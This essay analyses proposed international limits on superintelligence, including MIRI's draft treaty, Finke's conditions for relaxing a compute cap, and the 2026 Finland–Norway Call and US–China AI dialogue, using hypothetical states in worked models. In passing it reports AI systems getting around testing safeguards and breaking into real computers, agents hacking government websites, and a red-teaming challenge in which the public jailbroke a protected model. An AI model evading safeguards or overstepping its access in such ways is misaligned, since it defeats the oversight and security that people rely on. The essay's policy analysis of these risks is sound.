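Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. They point out that governments take strict precautions, in the nuclear industry for example, against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. The argument is strong, and most people would probably agree with it, but it still contains a value judgement about how much danger to accept for a given benefit. A government might expect much greater benefits from superintelligence than from a nuclear power station.

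### Whether it matters who builds it first

MIRI's other argument needs much less agreement about values. If anyone who builds superintelligence with present methods will almost certainly lose control of it, no democracy, dictatorship or company will get the future it wanted by building it. Even an official who fears Sudria's government more than anything else would have no reason to race against it, because Sudria would not control its superintelligence either. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the draft takes roughly this position, calling catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

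Once control looks possible, the builder's values matter again. Suppose, for example, that Norland gives a score of 100 to a superintelligence that it builds and controls, 50 to a freeze, −100 to a superintelligence that Sudria controls, and −900 to a loss of control. Suppose also that in a race one of the two will build a superintelligence, and that each would be equally likely to lose control of it. The table shows how confident Norland must be of winning before it prefers the race to a freeze.

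| Chance that the builder loses control | Norland prefers to race if its chance of winning exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 75% |
| 2% | 85% |
| 4% | 95% |
| 5% or more | No chance is high enough |

If Norland valued Sudria's future as highly as a freeze, at 50, the figure in the 2% row would drop from 85% to 39%. So when the risk is low, Norland's opinion of Sudria has a large effect on its decision. At a risk of 5% or more, it has no effect, because Norland would refuse to race even if it were certain to win.

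That limit is different for each government. Sudria accepted development up to a 50% risk, so below that level it would still care who won. Both governments could ignore who was winning only if they put the risk above 50%. The estimates that Scher and colleagues cite are mostly lower. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. In a survey that year, 38% of respondents who had published at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperformed people at every task. At those levels, a cautious government would support a freeze whoever was winning, but one that accepted more risk might not.

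The draft's neutrality therefore depends on a factual belief. A government that shares MIRI's forecast can sign without comparing a Norlandic future with a Sudrian one, but a government that puts the risk at 1% has to compare them. The argument also depends on all builders facing a similar risk. If Norland thought its own engineers had a 3% chance of losing control and Sudria's had a 60% chance, it might want to build first for safety, even if it had no objection to Sudria's way of life.

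Scher and colleagues set their forecast aside when they answer the charge that their plan would help authoritarians. They describe what could happen if somebody built a superintelligence that obeyed. Between one and ten people at a private company might control it, and Scher and colleagues think this threatens freedom far more than inspections do. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that superintelligence can be controlled, and if it can, it matters a good deal who controls it.

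*alignment to evil*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the worry further. Governments would set up any shutdown, so they would also decide how it ended. The post warns that authoritarians might capture the official project that finally built superintelligence, and that the result could be dystopia. If the halt succeeds and researchers learn to control superintelligence, the belief that made the text neutral will no longer be true. Norland and Sudria would then have to face the question they had been able to ignore, which outcomes are good, when the technology could give one of them what it wants.

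### The case for keeping the American lead

McBride and Thierer (2025) oppose any binding international limit on American AI. Their article, *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, appeared in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, ten months before MIRI published its draft. They regard technological dominance as a key part of American security and think China would use its dominance to weaken liberal norms. They argue that if the United States accepted limits, its rivals would catch up or overtake it, because governments break their promises when their security or prosperity is at stake.

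They also ask who would decide what "safe" or "fair" means. They report that people disagree about what a well-aligned model looks like even within most countries, so rival states with different traditions are unlikely to agree. They also think AI is harder to inspect than nuclear weapons, which need scarce materials and bulky equipment. Training is becoming cheaper, and companies and armies are unlikely to give inspectors the access to code and data they would need.

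MIRI's draft best answers the question about "safe" with its ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, which governments could adopt without agreeing on what a well-aligned model is or what AI should be allowed to say. They would still face that disagreement over the exemptions and the list of approved methods, but inspectors could do most of their daily work without resolving it.

Scher and colleagues share much of the Lawfare authors' distrust about cheating. They expect each superpower to suspect the other of hiding chips, so the United States and China would both use their intelligence services alongside the common inspections. Large data centres are hard to hide because they need a lot of electricity and give off heat that satellites can detect. Small ones are much harder to find, and Scher and colleagues allow two years to find the smallest clusters covered by the agreement. They estimate that smugglers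 have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China. A few researchers working on a new kind of AI with ordinary computers might escape notice.

The draft also has a weakness that would worry McBride and Thierer, which is that every member of the Executive Council must consent to an inspection of a suspected secret site. With only the United States and China on the Council, either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other could not then send inspectors, though it would still have its satellites, its spies and any whistleblowers, and would presumably treat the refusal as evidence.

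Giving inspectors access could also lead to leaks. Before any training run that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the developer would have to show officials all its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve in writing. Inspectors could not take storage devices away, but they could remember what they had read. Scher and colleagues list leaks among the agreement's drawbacks and do not claim to have solved the problem.

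McBride and Thierer also fear that foreign governments would press Americans to give up some First Amendment protection for speech. Article VIII makes that fear more concrete because it bans publishing and teaching prohibited research. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent, an American law that makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produces it. They add that the law's constitutionality remains unresolved because the government dropped a 1979 case that might have settled it. Norland's courts could strike down Article VIII even if Sudria's enforced it.

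Both sides agree that the United States should not stop alone. Scher and colleagues expect that if it did, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They conclude that everybody should stop together, while McBride and Thierer conclude that the United States should keep going. Better inspections might reduce this disagreement but would not end it, because the two sides also disagree about the danger. McBride and Thierer cite research suggesting that AI is unlikely to create new biological, chemical or nuclear threats, and they expect continued American leadership to benefit the world. If they are right, the agreement would give up those benefits to prevent an unlikely danger, whereas if MIRI is right, continuing the race would kill everyone, whichever country was ahead.

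### A freeze between a leader and a follower

A limit that applies equally to everyone can still favour one side. Suppose Norland trained its best model with 10²⁶ operations before the agreement and Sudria trained its best with 10²⁵. Both may keep running those models, but Sudria may not train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Nor may it use more than 10²³ operations, 1% of what it used to train its old model, in any single round of further training on that model. Norland would keep the better model for as long as the agreement lasted.

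Scher and colleagues nevertheless say that the agreement gives up the American lead, and they are partly right. The leader would keep its present advantage but lose the chance to turn it into a decisive one. It would also share power equally with the follower, because each would have a veto on the Executive Council.

The chip rules are also mixed. Officials would normally approve sales of AI chips between members, which would help Sudria if it has too few, but nothing obliges Norland to sell. The Executive Council would have to agree to each transfer of chipmaking machines, and Norland could refuse. Article VIII also restricts advances in chip manufacturing, but it does not specify whether that covers a country learning to make chips that others already make. China, which is building its own supply chain, would want this clarified before signing.

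The freeze favours Norland if Sudria would otherwise have gained ground, and favours Sudria if Norland would otherwise have pulled further ahead. Each government might sign because it expects that it would otherwise have lost ground. This would resemble Mongin's spurious unanimity, since one of them might oppose the agreement if they shared the same forecast.

Westmark would be a follower with no veto. It could use chips under supervision, suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years. But the Council would not have to adopt its suggestions, and an amendment would take effect once the Council's members agreed. Scher and colleagues defend the small Council on the grounds that it reflects who builds advanced AI and can make decisions quickly. If the Council's decisions kept Westmark behind for decades, it could withdraw, but it would have to give up its large clusters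 within a year.

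## When the limits may be lifted: leaving the criteria to a later procedure

Westmark would accept a freeze more readily if it knew what would end the freeze. Norland and Sudria would also want to know, since one may hope for a short halt and the other for a long one. But nobody can yet describe a test that would show superintelligence to be safe, so negotiators may prefer to set the limits now and leave the criteria for lifting them to a later procedure.

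Finke, whose paper is mainly about this problem, calls a condition that loosens the limits once it is met a relaxation condition. A termination condition ends the agreement for good. Under a compute cap the two differ only in degree, because parties that raise the cap far enough have in effect ended the treaty. Finke imagines a treaty with such a cap, signed by the NATO countries and China but not by weaker states, in which no signatory can switch off another's chips. Governments would then comply mainly to protect their reputations.

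### How earlier treaties end

None of the treaties Finke surveyed has criteria for ending it entirely. Their exit clauses mostly deal with a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

Some of the treaties set an end date instead. START, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union to cut their long-range nuclear weapons, had a fifteen-year term. New START, a later replacement, had a ten-year term, which the two governments extended once, by five years. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, accusing the United States of breaking the terms, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, allowed any party to terminate it for everyone as of the end of 1936 or later, with two years' notice and no explanation. Japan gave notice in 1934.

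The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required its members to decide by majority, twenty-five years after it entered into force, whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. It did not give them the option of letting it lapse, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

Most arms-control treaties also allow a party to leave if the party itself decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. In 2002 the United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which President George W. Bush said hindered defence against terrorists and rogue states.

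North Korea's use of the clause led to a dispute that has never ended. In March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it suspended the notice in June, one day before the required three months ran out. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving, citing hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and claimed that only one day of notice remained. Many other members have not recognised the withdrawal, and the United States considers North Korea to be in violation of the treaty. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The Security Council responded with sanctions, but these did not stop the programme, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

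In an AI treaty, the same clause would let each government decide by its own values when it may withdraw. If Sudria used permitted AI systems to run its courts and police, Norland could call that an extraordinary event, withdraw, and resume training. Sudria would consider the withdrawal illegitimate, and nobody would have the authority to settle the dispute.

### Four tests and seven kinds of condition

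Finke proposes four tests for a relaxation condition. It should be accurate, holding if and only if the parties have dealt with the risks of advanced AI, even though companies with money at stake will try to satisfy it by any means available. It should be verifiable, leaving no doubt about whether it holds. It should preserve sovereignty by giving a government that changes its mind a plausible way out. Finke thinks governments without one are more likely to cheat. Finally, similar conditions should have worked in earlier treaties.

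Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order depends on assumptions about the signatories, including that they expect large economic gains from developing AI safely and fear it about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
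| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Criteria that the parties specify later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

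These grades are Finke's own qualitative judgments. A fixed date for lifting the limits scores badly on accuracy because it has no connection to how dangerous AI will be by then. Developers who expect the limits not to be renewed could also spend the final year preparing to train much larger models.

A period without incidents is also weak evidence that the limits can be lifted. Finke cites a database that lists 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. Even if the yearly total fell to zero, that would only describe systems built under the cap, and a more capable system might behave differently. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident on purpose.

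A single global project that replaced the competing companies could slow down whenever it needed to, but it would need its own criteria for when to proceed. If the condition for lifting the limits required a certain state to take part, that state could keep them in force by staying out.

"Preparedness" covers safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI. It is the only condition with a high grade for accuracy, but it is still easy to misjudge. In an experiment Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers in ten test cases, and none succeeded in all ten. The researchers then opened the challenge to the public, and several people succeeded in all ten within five days. If the first result had counted as proof of safety under a treaty, the treaty's limits would have been relaxed too early.

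### Agreeing on why AI is limited

A government can sign a compute cap without giving its reasons, which is much of the cap's appeal. But Finke points out that the parties can't write an accurate condition for relaxing the cap unless they agree on why they are limiting AI.

For example, Norland and Sudria might both sign a cap because they fear losing control of AI, while Norland also fears a state so powerful that its citizens can never remove it. Five years later, engineers find a reliable way to make AI systems obey their owners. Sudria no longer has a reason for the cap, but Norland's second reason has become stronger, because AI that always obeys the state would give it the kind of power Norland feared. The discovery therefore meets a condition for lifting the cap that accurately reflects Sudria's reasons, but not one that reflects Norland's.

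Finke suggests surveying American and Chinese experts about the risks of AI and the most promising ways to address them. Finke expects that such a survey would produce contradictory answers and no clear majority today, but thinks beliefs will converge as the risks become more apparent. Convergence is plausible for beliefs about how AI behaves, but there is less reason to expect that Norland would come to accept Sudria's state.

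### Limits first, criteria later

Finke therefore recommends the last kind of condition in the table. It has no grade for accuracy, the test Finke considers most important, because its accuracy depends on criteria that nobody has written yet.

The model is the *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, which governments adopted in March 1985. Its parties promised "appropriate measures" against human activities likely to damage the ozone layer, but they committed mainly to research and accepted no binding limit on any chemical. Two years later, they agreed on binding limits in the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*.

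Finke would reverse the order for AI because it advances much faster than ozone depletion did. The limits would apply from the first day, while the parties worked out when to relax them. Slow talks would then favour the cautious parties, at least until the treaty's term ran out, whereas before 1987 every month without an agreement favoured the companies that made ozone-depleting chemicals.

The Montreal Protocol is also a precedent for choosing a default. Its original text required each party, from July 1998, to keep its consumption of the main ozone-depleting chemicals at or below half the 1986 level. The cut would apply "unless the Parties decide otherwise" by a two-thirds majority that also represented at least two-thirds of total consumption. A government that doubted the science therefore needed a large coalition to prevent the cut. Experts had to review the evidence at least every four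 years from 1990. After a review, the parties could tighten the limits, by consensus if possible and by a two-thirds vote as a last resort.

The ozone negotiators had an easier task. They argued about costs, and for a time about the science, but hardly anyone wanted a thinner ozone layer. Chemists could measure the ozone, and companies found substitutes for most of the chemicals. No instrument can measure whether a superintelligence would stay under control, and Norland and Sudria each see the other's success as one of the dangers.

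Finke recommends a five-year cap, during which the parties set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing it. These conditions must address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and "catastrophic societal developments". The proposal needs the approval of the parties, or of a subset they have chosen in advance. If they cannot agree after five years, they may extend the cap by two years or end it. A party may also withdraw after extraordinary events, with the four months' notice described earlier. Finke cites a study of 86 agreements, about seven in ten of which have a longer notice period. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

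The phrase about societal developments is broad enough that Norland could apply it to an all-powerful state and Sudria to a society that nobody governs. The new organisation would have to choose between these meanings or write conditions that excluded both.

### Three ways out

The MIRI draft and a well-known public statement handle the exit differently.

| | What has to happen | Who decides | If they never agree |
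|---|---|---|---|
| Finke | The parties accept conditions that a new organisation has proposed, and developers meet them | The parties, or a chosen subset | The limits end, unless the parties extend them |
| MIRI draft | Suggested: years of success in alignment research, consensus that the methods work, controls on misuse, and a monitored global project | The Executive Council, by consensus | The limits stay |
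| Statement on Superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in | Not specified | The prohibition stays |

Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the limits in their explanation of the draft, but the draft's fifteen articles do not mention them. The Council could therefore lift the limits before scientists had met the conditions, or keep the limits after scientists had met every one. Scher and colleagues add that leaders may also want to require progress on unemployment, concentrated power and geopolitical instability. They think a five-year pause might be too short, since nobody knows how hard it will be to align AI systems with the goals that people intend. They think it is safer to prepare for a long halt and shorten it later.

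The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met. The first deals only with safety and control, and the second requires public buy-in. The statement had more than 71,000 signatures by July 2026. Its introduction mentions fears of economic obsolescence, lost freedom, threats to national security and extinction. Someone who signed for fear of losing their work or freedom has to rely on the second condition, which covers those fears because voters can reject even a perfectly controllable superintelligence for any reason.

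Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025) reports an argument about these conditions. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, wrote that he would have stayed silent if the statement had said "never". He objected to waiting until someone had proved the technology safe, because he did not see how existing research could continue in the meantime. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had assumed that the exit clause was a concession to people like Ball. The physicist Max Tegmark replied that people were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour".

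Tegmark's reply is reasonable for a petition, but officials who apply a treaty need the definitions. Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. Somebody would then have to decide what level is acceptable, and to whom. In the 2023 survey mentioned earlier, 62% of the researchers gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 10% chance. If "broad consensus" means 60% of scientists and "safely" means a risk below 10%, they had arguably met the first condition two years before the statement appeared. They may never meet it if the thresholds are 95% of scientists and a risk below one in a thousand.

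### When the talks fail

In the worked model, the default rule decided the result when Norland and Sudria faced a 10% risk of catastrophe and each had a veto. The default in Finke's plan is that the cap ends after five years unless the parties agree otherwise. Sudria, which is keener to develop, could reject every proposal from the new organisation and wait for the cap to end.

Finke requires the parties' consent so that the conditions are neither too lax nor too strict. But if the treaty lapses when they disagree, consent protects them mainly against strict conditions. If Norland vetoed a lax condition, it would get no condition at all, so it might accept almost any condition.

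In the model, development at a 10% risk is worth 80 points to Sudria and 0 to Norland, which values a freeze at 50. If two more years of research reduced the risk to 5%, development would be worth 90 to Sudria and 50 to Norland. Sudria would vote for the extension only if it lost less than 10 points from the delay, even though Norland would gain far more than that. Norland might have to pay Sudria to agree.

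If the limits continue when talks fail, as in the MIRI draft, the most cautious party gains. If research reduced the risk to 6% and then stalled, development would be worth 88 points to Sudria and the freeze would be worth 0. Norland would get 40 from development and 50 from the freeze, so it would refuse to lift the limits, and they could last for decades.

A short withdrawal period weakens this second default. If Sudria could leave on four months' notice, it could resume development without Norland's agreement, as long as it was willing to accept the damage to its reputation. The MIRI draft prevents this by requiring a departing state to give up its large clusters.

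There is still a good argument for letting the treaty lapse, because Sudria might refuse to sign anything that gave Norland an endless veto, and five years of limits may be better than none. Negotiators could also choose a default between letting the limits lapse and keeping them indefinitely. For example, a cap of 10²⁴ operations could double every year unless both governments agreed to hold it, passing 10²⁶ after seven years. Norland would find this too fast and Sudria too slow, but neither could get its favourite policy just by refusing to negotiate. They would still have to agree on the rate of increase, and their values would affect which rate each preferred.

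### Whether a procedure can be neutral

Norland and Sudria might hope to avoid these disputes by agreeing on a fair procedure and accepting whatever it produces. Similarly, some people in AI ethics would rather not choose an AI system's values themselves, so they propose that it should follow the combined views of society.

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) argues that designers cannot avoid the choice this way, because society has no single combined view. They must decide whose views count, how to identify those views, and how to combine them. They cannot leave these decisions to the process, because it cannot start until they are made. Baum compares this to the problem of deciding who gets to vote on who gets to vote. In the United States, for instance, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

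Baum and Slavkovik (2025; a different Baum) reach a similar conclusion in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. They argue that combining people's views is itself a moral decision, and that it moves the moral dispute to where it may be harder to see. Both papers are about designing machines, but negotiators writing a treaty procedure have to make the same decisions.

The choice of members can settle many votes in advance. Finke's signatories are NATO's 32 members and China. If each state had one vote and a two-thirds majority could lift the cap, 22 NATO members could lift it over China's objection. If the rule were consensus, any single state, including China or Iceland, could block the change. Neither rule would give a vote to other people with a stake in the decision. Baum notes that about a quarter of humanity is under fifteen, and that future generations could vastly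 outnumber everyone alive today. A long halt may lead to the deaths of people who are ill now and protect people who do not exist yet, so it matters a great deal whether anyone represents those future people.

The parties to the ozone treaties changed their voting rule for a related reason. At first, a two-thirds vote to adjust the limits also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which gave the heaviest users great influence. A 1990 amendment, published by UNEP, replaced the consumption requirement with separate majorities of the developing countries and of the others, so either group could block a change. An AI treaty that weighted votes by chips would favour Norland, while one that required a majority of countries without advanced chips would give Westmark and others like it a collective veto.

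The public's view also depends on how it is measured. The organisers of the superintelligence statement reported a poll in which 64% agreed with its position and 5% supported the status quo. Norland might ask for a referendum in every country before lifting the limits. Sudria might reply that its parliament already speaks for the public.

Negotiators may expect experts to be more neutral, but they have to choose the question. Suppose a council estimates a 2% chance of human extinction over the next 25 years if the parties lift the limits and 1% if they keep them. It also estimates that the medical advances from lifting them would save 100 million lives in that time.

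| Question to the experts | Answer | Implied decision |
|---|---|---|
| Is the chance of extinction below 5% without the limits? | Yes | Lift them |
| Would lifting the limits double the chance of extinction? | Yes | Keep them |
| Would lifting them save more people now alive than it is expected to kill? | Yes, about 100 million against 80 million | Lift them |
| Is that still true if future generations count? | Probably not | Keep them |

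The experts' estimates are the same in every row. The 80 million is the extra 1% chance multiplied by about eight billion people. Whoever wrote the question into the treaty would have decided how much risk was acceptable and whose lives counted, perhaps years before the council met.

### Accepting a procedure and disliking its result

These critics show that a procedure favours some values over others, but parties with different values may still be able to accept one. People who vote for a losing candidate usually accept the result, even if they know that another electoral system would have produced a different winner. Baum himself describes the moral idea behind this, that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Norland could accept a slightly unfavourable voting rule because it treats Norland as an equal, or because no treaty would be worse.

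Uncertainty can also help the parties agree. When they sign, neither knows who will be ahead in five years or what the experts will find, so it is harder to tell which rule will favour whom. Once they know, each will argue for the rule that helps it. This supports Finke's two stages, provided that the parties fix the membership and voting rule at the start and leave only the criteria open.

The argument fails if the states cannot agree on what a fair procedure is. If Sudria has ten times as many people as Norland, it may ask for votes in proportion to population, while Norland asks for one vote per state. Both rules are familiar ideas of fairness. The states would need another procedure to choose between the rules, and would disagree about that procedure for the same reasons.

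A government may also accept a procedure and then reject its result. Suppose Norland expects 40 points without a treaty. If it signs, it has an even chance of winning a later vote, and would get 100 points if it won and 10 if it lost. That averages 55, so it signs. If it then loses the vote, it can stay and get 10 points, or leave and get 40 minus the penalty for leaving, so it will stay only if the penalty is more than 30 points. In Finke's scenario the penalty is mainly a damaged reputation, which may not be enough to keep a government in the treaty.

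Finally, the first decision to lift the limits on superintelligence might be irreversible, whereas voters who lose an election can try again. A party that considers the possible result intolerable has little reason to accept even a fair vote. It would probably insist on a veto, and the default rule would then matter again.

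## The Call for Control and the US-China dialogue of September 2026

Governments published two short texts about the most capable AI systems in one week of September 2026. Finland and Norway launched a joint appeal at UN headquarters in New York on 21 September. Four days later, the White House announced that the United States and China had established a dialogue on AI and would set up a channel for incidents. Neither text is a treaty or contains a voting rule or a veto.

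### The wording of the Call

The appeal, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has fewer than 250 words. The leaders begin with AI's potential and some recent warning signs, including AI systems that got around testing safeguards and broke into real-world computers. They then state two things that must be true of AI and end with demands on companies, governments and UN member states.

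| Clause | Kind | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" | Outcome | Which humans |
| AI must be developed and used "in line with international law" | Existing standard | Which obligations bind each state |
| No wider gap between countries in access to AI's benefits | Outcome | How to measure the gap |
| Testing and independent evaluation before release | Procedure | What counts as failing, and what happens then |
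| Shared reports of serious safety incidents | Procedure | What is serious |
| A possible institution that convenes states when systems cross capability thresholds | Procedure | The thresholds, and what the states may decide |

A person directs a system by giving it orders, oversees it by watching what it does, and controls it if they can stop or correct it. The clause is constructively ambiguous about who must oversee the system, so Norland and Sudria could dispute whether Norland's privately owned agents satisfy it, much as they disputed the meaning of "loss of control".

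The clause about access would please Westmark, which buys its AI from Norland and found nothing about access on the minimal lists. But the clause only requires that the gap not widen. Suppose Norland has ten units of computing power and Westmark has one, and both then double. Norland could call the gap unchanged because the ratio is still ten to one, while Westmark could say it has doubled because the difference has grown from nine units to eighteen.

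The Call does not use the words "human rights" or "democracy". International law holds each state to the human rights treaties it has ratified, much as Article 4 of the Council of Europe convention does, so the obligations differ from state to state.

The leaders want companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory" testing before release. A company can test its own models, but only a government can make testing mandatory for all companies, and the signatories do not promise to do that. Testing before release would also come too late for some of the dangers they describe. If a system can get around a test's safeguards and break into other computers, developers would need safety rules for the test itself.

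The proposed institution is the most ambitious part of the Call. In Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compares it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends its own inspectors and can report a violation to the UN Security Council. But the leaders who signed the Call ask UN members only to "explore creating" a body that could "enable verification", and a government could satisfy that request by attending a meeting.

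They also leave the default unspecified. If a laboratory's model crosses an agreed threshold, the laboratory might be allowed to keep training until ministers agree to stop it, or it might have to stop until they agree to let it resume. The Call is compatible with both rules. As in the worked model, the choice between them could decide the outcome whenever Norland and Sudria disagreed.

### Who endorsed it

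Twenty-two leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission endorsed the Call at its launch, and it stayed open for others to join. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the 20. The first demand was therefore addressed mainly to companies whose governments had not endorsed the Call.

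The list is still politically varied, with Denmark and Canada alongside Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. Eight of the countries are outside the Council of Europe, and only one of those eight, Canada, has signed the Council's AI convention. This is weak evidence that leaving democracy out of a text attracts more countries, because six of the eight had no part in drafting the convention and could not have signed it yet, and endorsing an appeal commits a government to far less than joining a treaty.

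The absent governments do not seem to object to the central phrase. President Xi Jinping said at his November meeting with President Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke that month of keeping human judgment "firmly in command". The institution is more likely to be an obstacle, at least for Washington. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Trump opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

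UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call the day it launched and urged member states to explore the proposed institution. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief the same day. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) describes the brief as covering AI safety and the risk of losing human control. The panel could help governments choose capability thresholds by estimating how dangerous a given ability is, but governments would still have to decide how much danger to tolerate.

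### One dialogue with two names

American and Chinese officials held a first conversation about AI before their presidents announced the dialogue. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that it took place during the eighth round of their trade talks. Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and each government published its own account of what the two had agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts.

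| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | They agreed on its establishment |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

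Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", a term he introduced because he disliked the word "artificial". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese account still uses "AI".

For now the difference is mostly one of labels, since officials on both sides mean the same technology, but it could still cause trouble in a treaty. A clause that prohibited superintelligence would ban today's chatbots if the word were read as the White House uses it, though not as researchers do. If a later administration went back to the researchers' meaning, a channel for "SI incidents" could end up covering only systems that may not exist yet.

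The two names are also an unusual case of constructive ambiguity, because each government used its own word in its own statement without having to accept the other's. The ambiguity in the words both accounts share matters more. The phrase "risks and benefits" leaves open which risks the governments have in mind and whose benefits count, and neither account defines an incident.

### What counts as an incident

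The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, who asked whether an incident meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would sit at each end of the channel. These questions are practical because a central banker would be the first to notice a market crash, a cyber command would be the first to notice an intrusion, and each would need to know whom to call.

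In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, raises similar concerns. It argues that the two countries must first agree on what a major risk is and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. It says they should then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one of them fails to report. The account attributes the lack of detail in September to a shortage of time.

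Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a hotline could be "a step in the right direction". He cited OpenAI agents that had hacked into websites earlier in the year, including an Australian government data portal. He did not see how the United States or China could assure the other that a similar incident between them was not a deliberate attack.

A calculation shows what the channel could do and why the definition matters. Suppose AI agents from Norland break into the computers that run Sudria's power grid, and Sudria initially sees a 30% chance that Norland ordered the attack. Sudria expects Norland to call after 90% of accidents, and to call and falsely claim an accident after 20% of deliberate attacks.

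| What Sudria expects of Norland | Chance of an attack if Norland calls | Chance of an attack if Norland is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Calls after 90% of accidents and 20% of attacks | 9% | 77% |
| Calls after 90% of accidents and 90% of attacks | 30% | 30% |

In the first row, the call reduces Sudria's suspicion from 30% to 9%. But silence now looks hostile, so if Norland stays silent because its officials do not regard a brief intrusion as an incident, Sudria may conclude that it is probably under attack. A channel with a duty to report but no shared definition of an incident could therefore make an accident more dangerous than having no channel. In the second row, Norland would lie as readily as it would tell the truth, so Sudria learns nothing from its call.

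Norland could make its call more convincing by sending evidence that Sudria can check, such as the addresses from which the agents operate. An attacker would be reluctant to reveal these, because Sudria could then block them. The two governments would need to trust each other less, but Norland would have to authorize its engineers in advance to share such information with a rival.

Countries could also disagree over values when defining what to report, because Sudria might want to include foreign AI systems that help its citizens organise protests. A narrow definition, covering only systems that act on another country's computers without anyone's orders, would avoid this dispute but leave out Wu's market crash and stolen model.

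### The meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Before leaving for China, Bessent told reporters that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences on AI. He expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to establish the direct channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* and The Straits Times.

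Afterwards, Bessent said in a television interview that one result of the meeting was an agreement that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him more fully as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes.

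Bessent's two phrases differ in scope, since "any" decision covers much more than a "major" action. "Involved" is also weaker than "in charge". Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve an entire operation at once. If an AI system proposes 200 targets and an officer spends thirty seconds on each, the checks take 100 minutes. Approving the whole list at once takes a moment, and a human has still been involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits commanders could come to rely on a machine's recommendations under wartime pressure. He also said that China's army wants AI partly so that it can act faster than its opponents. In September, the Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command.

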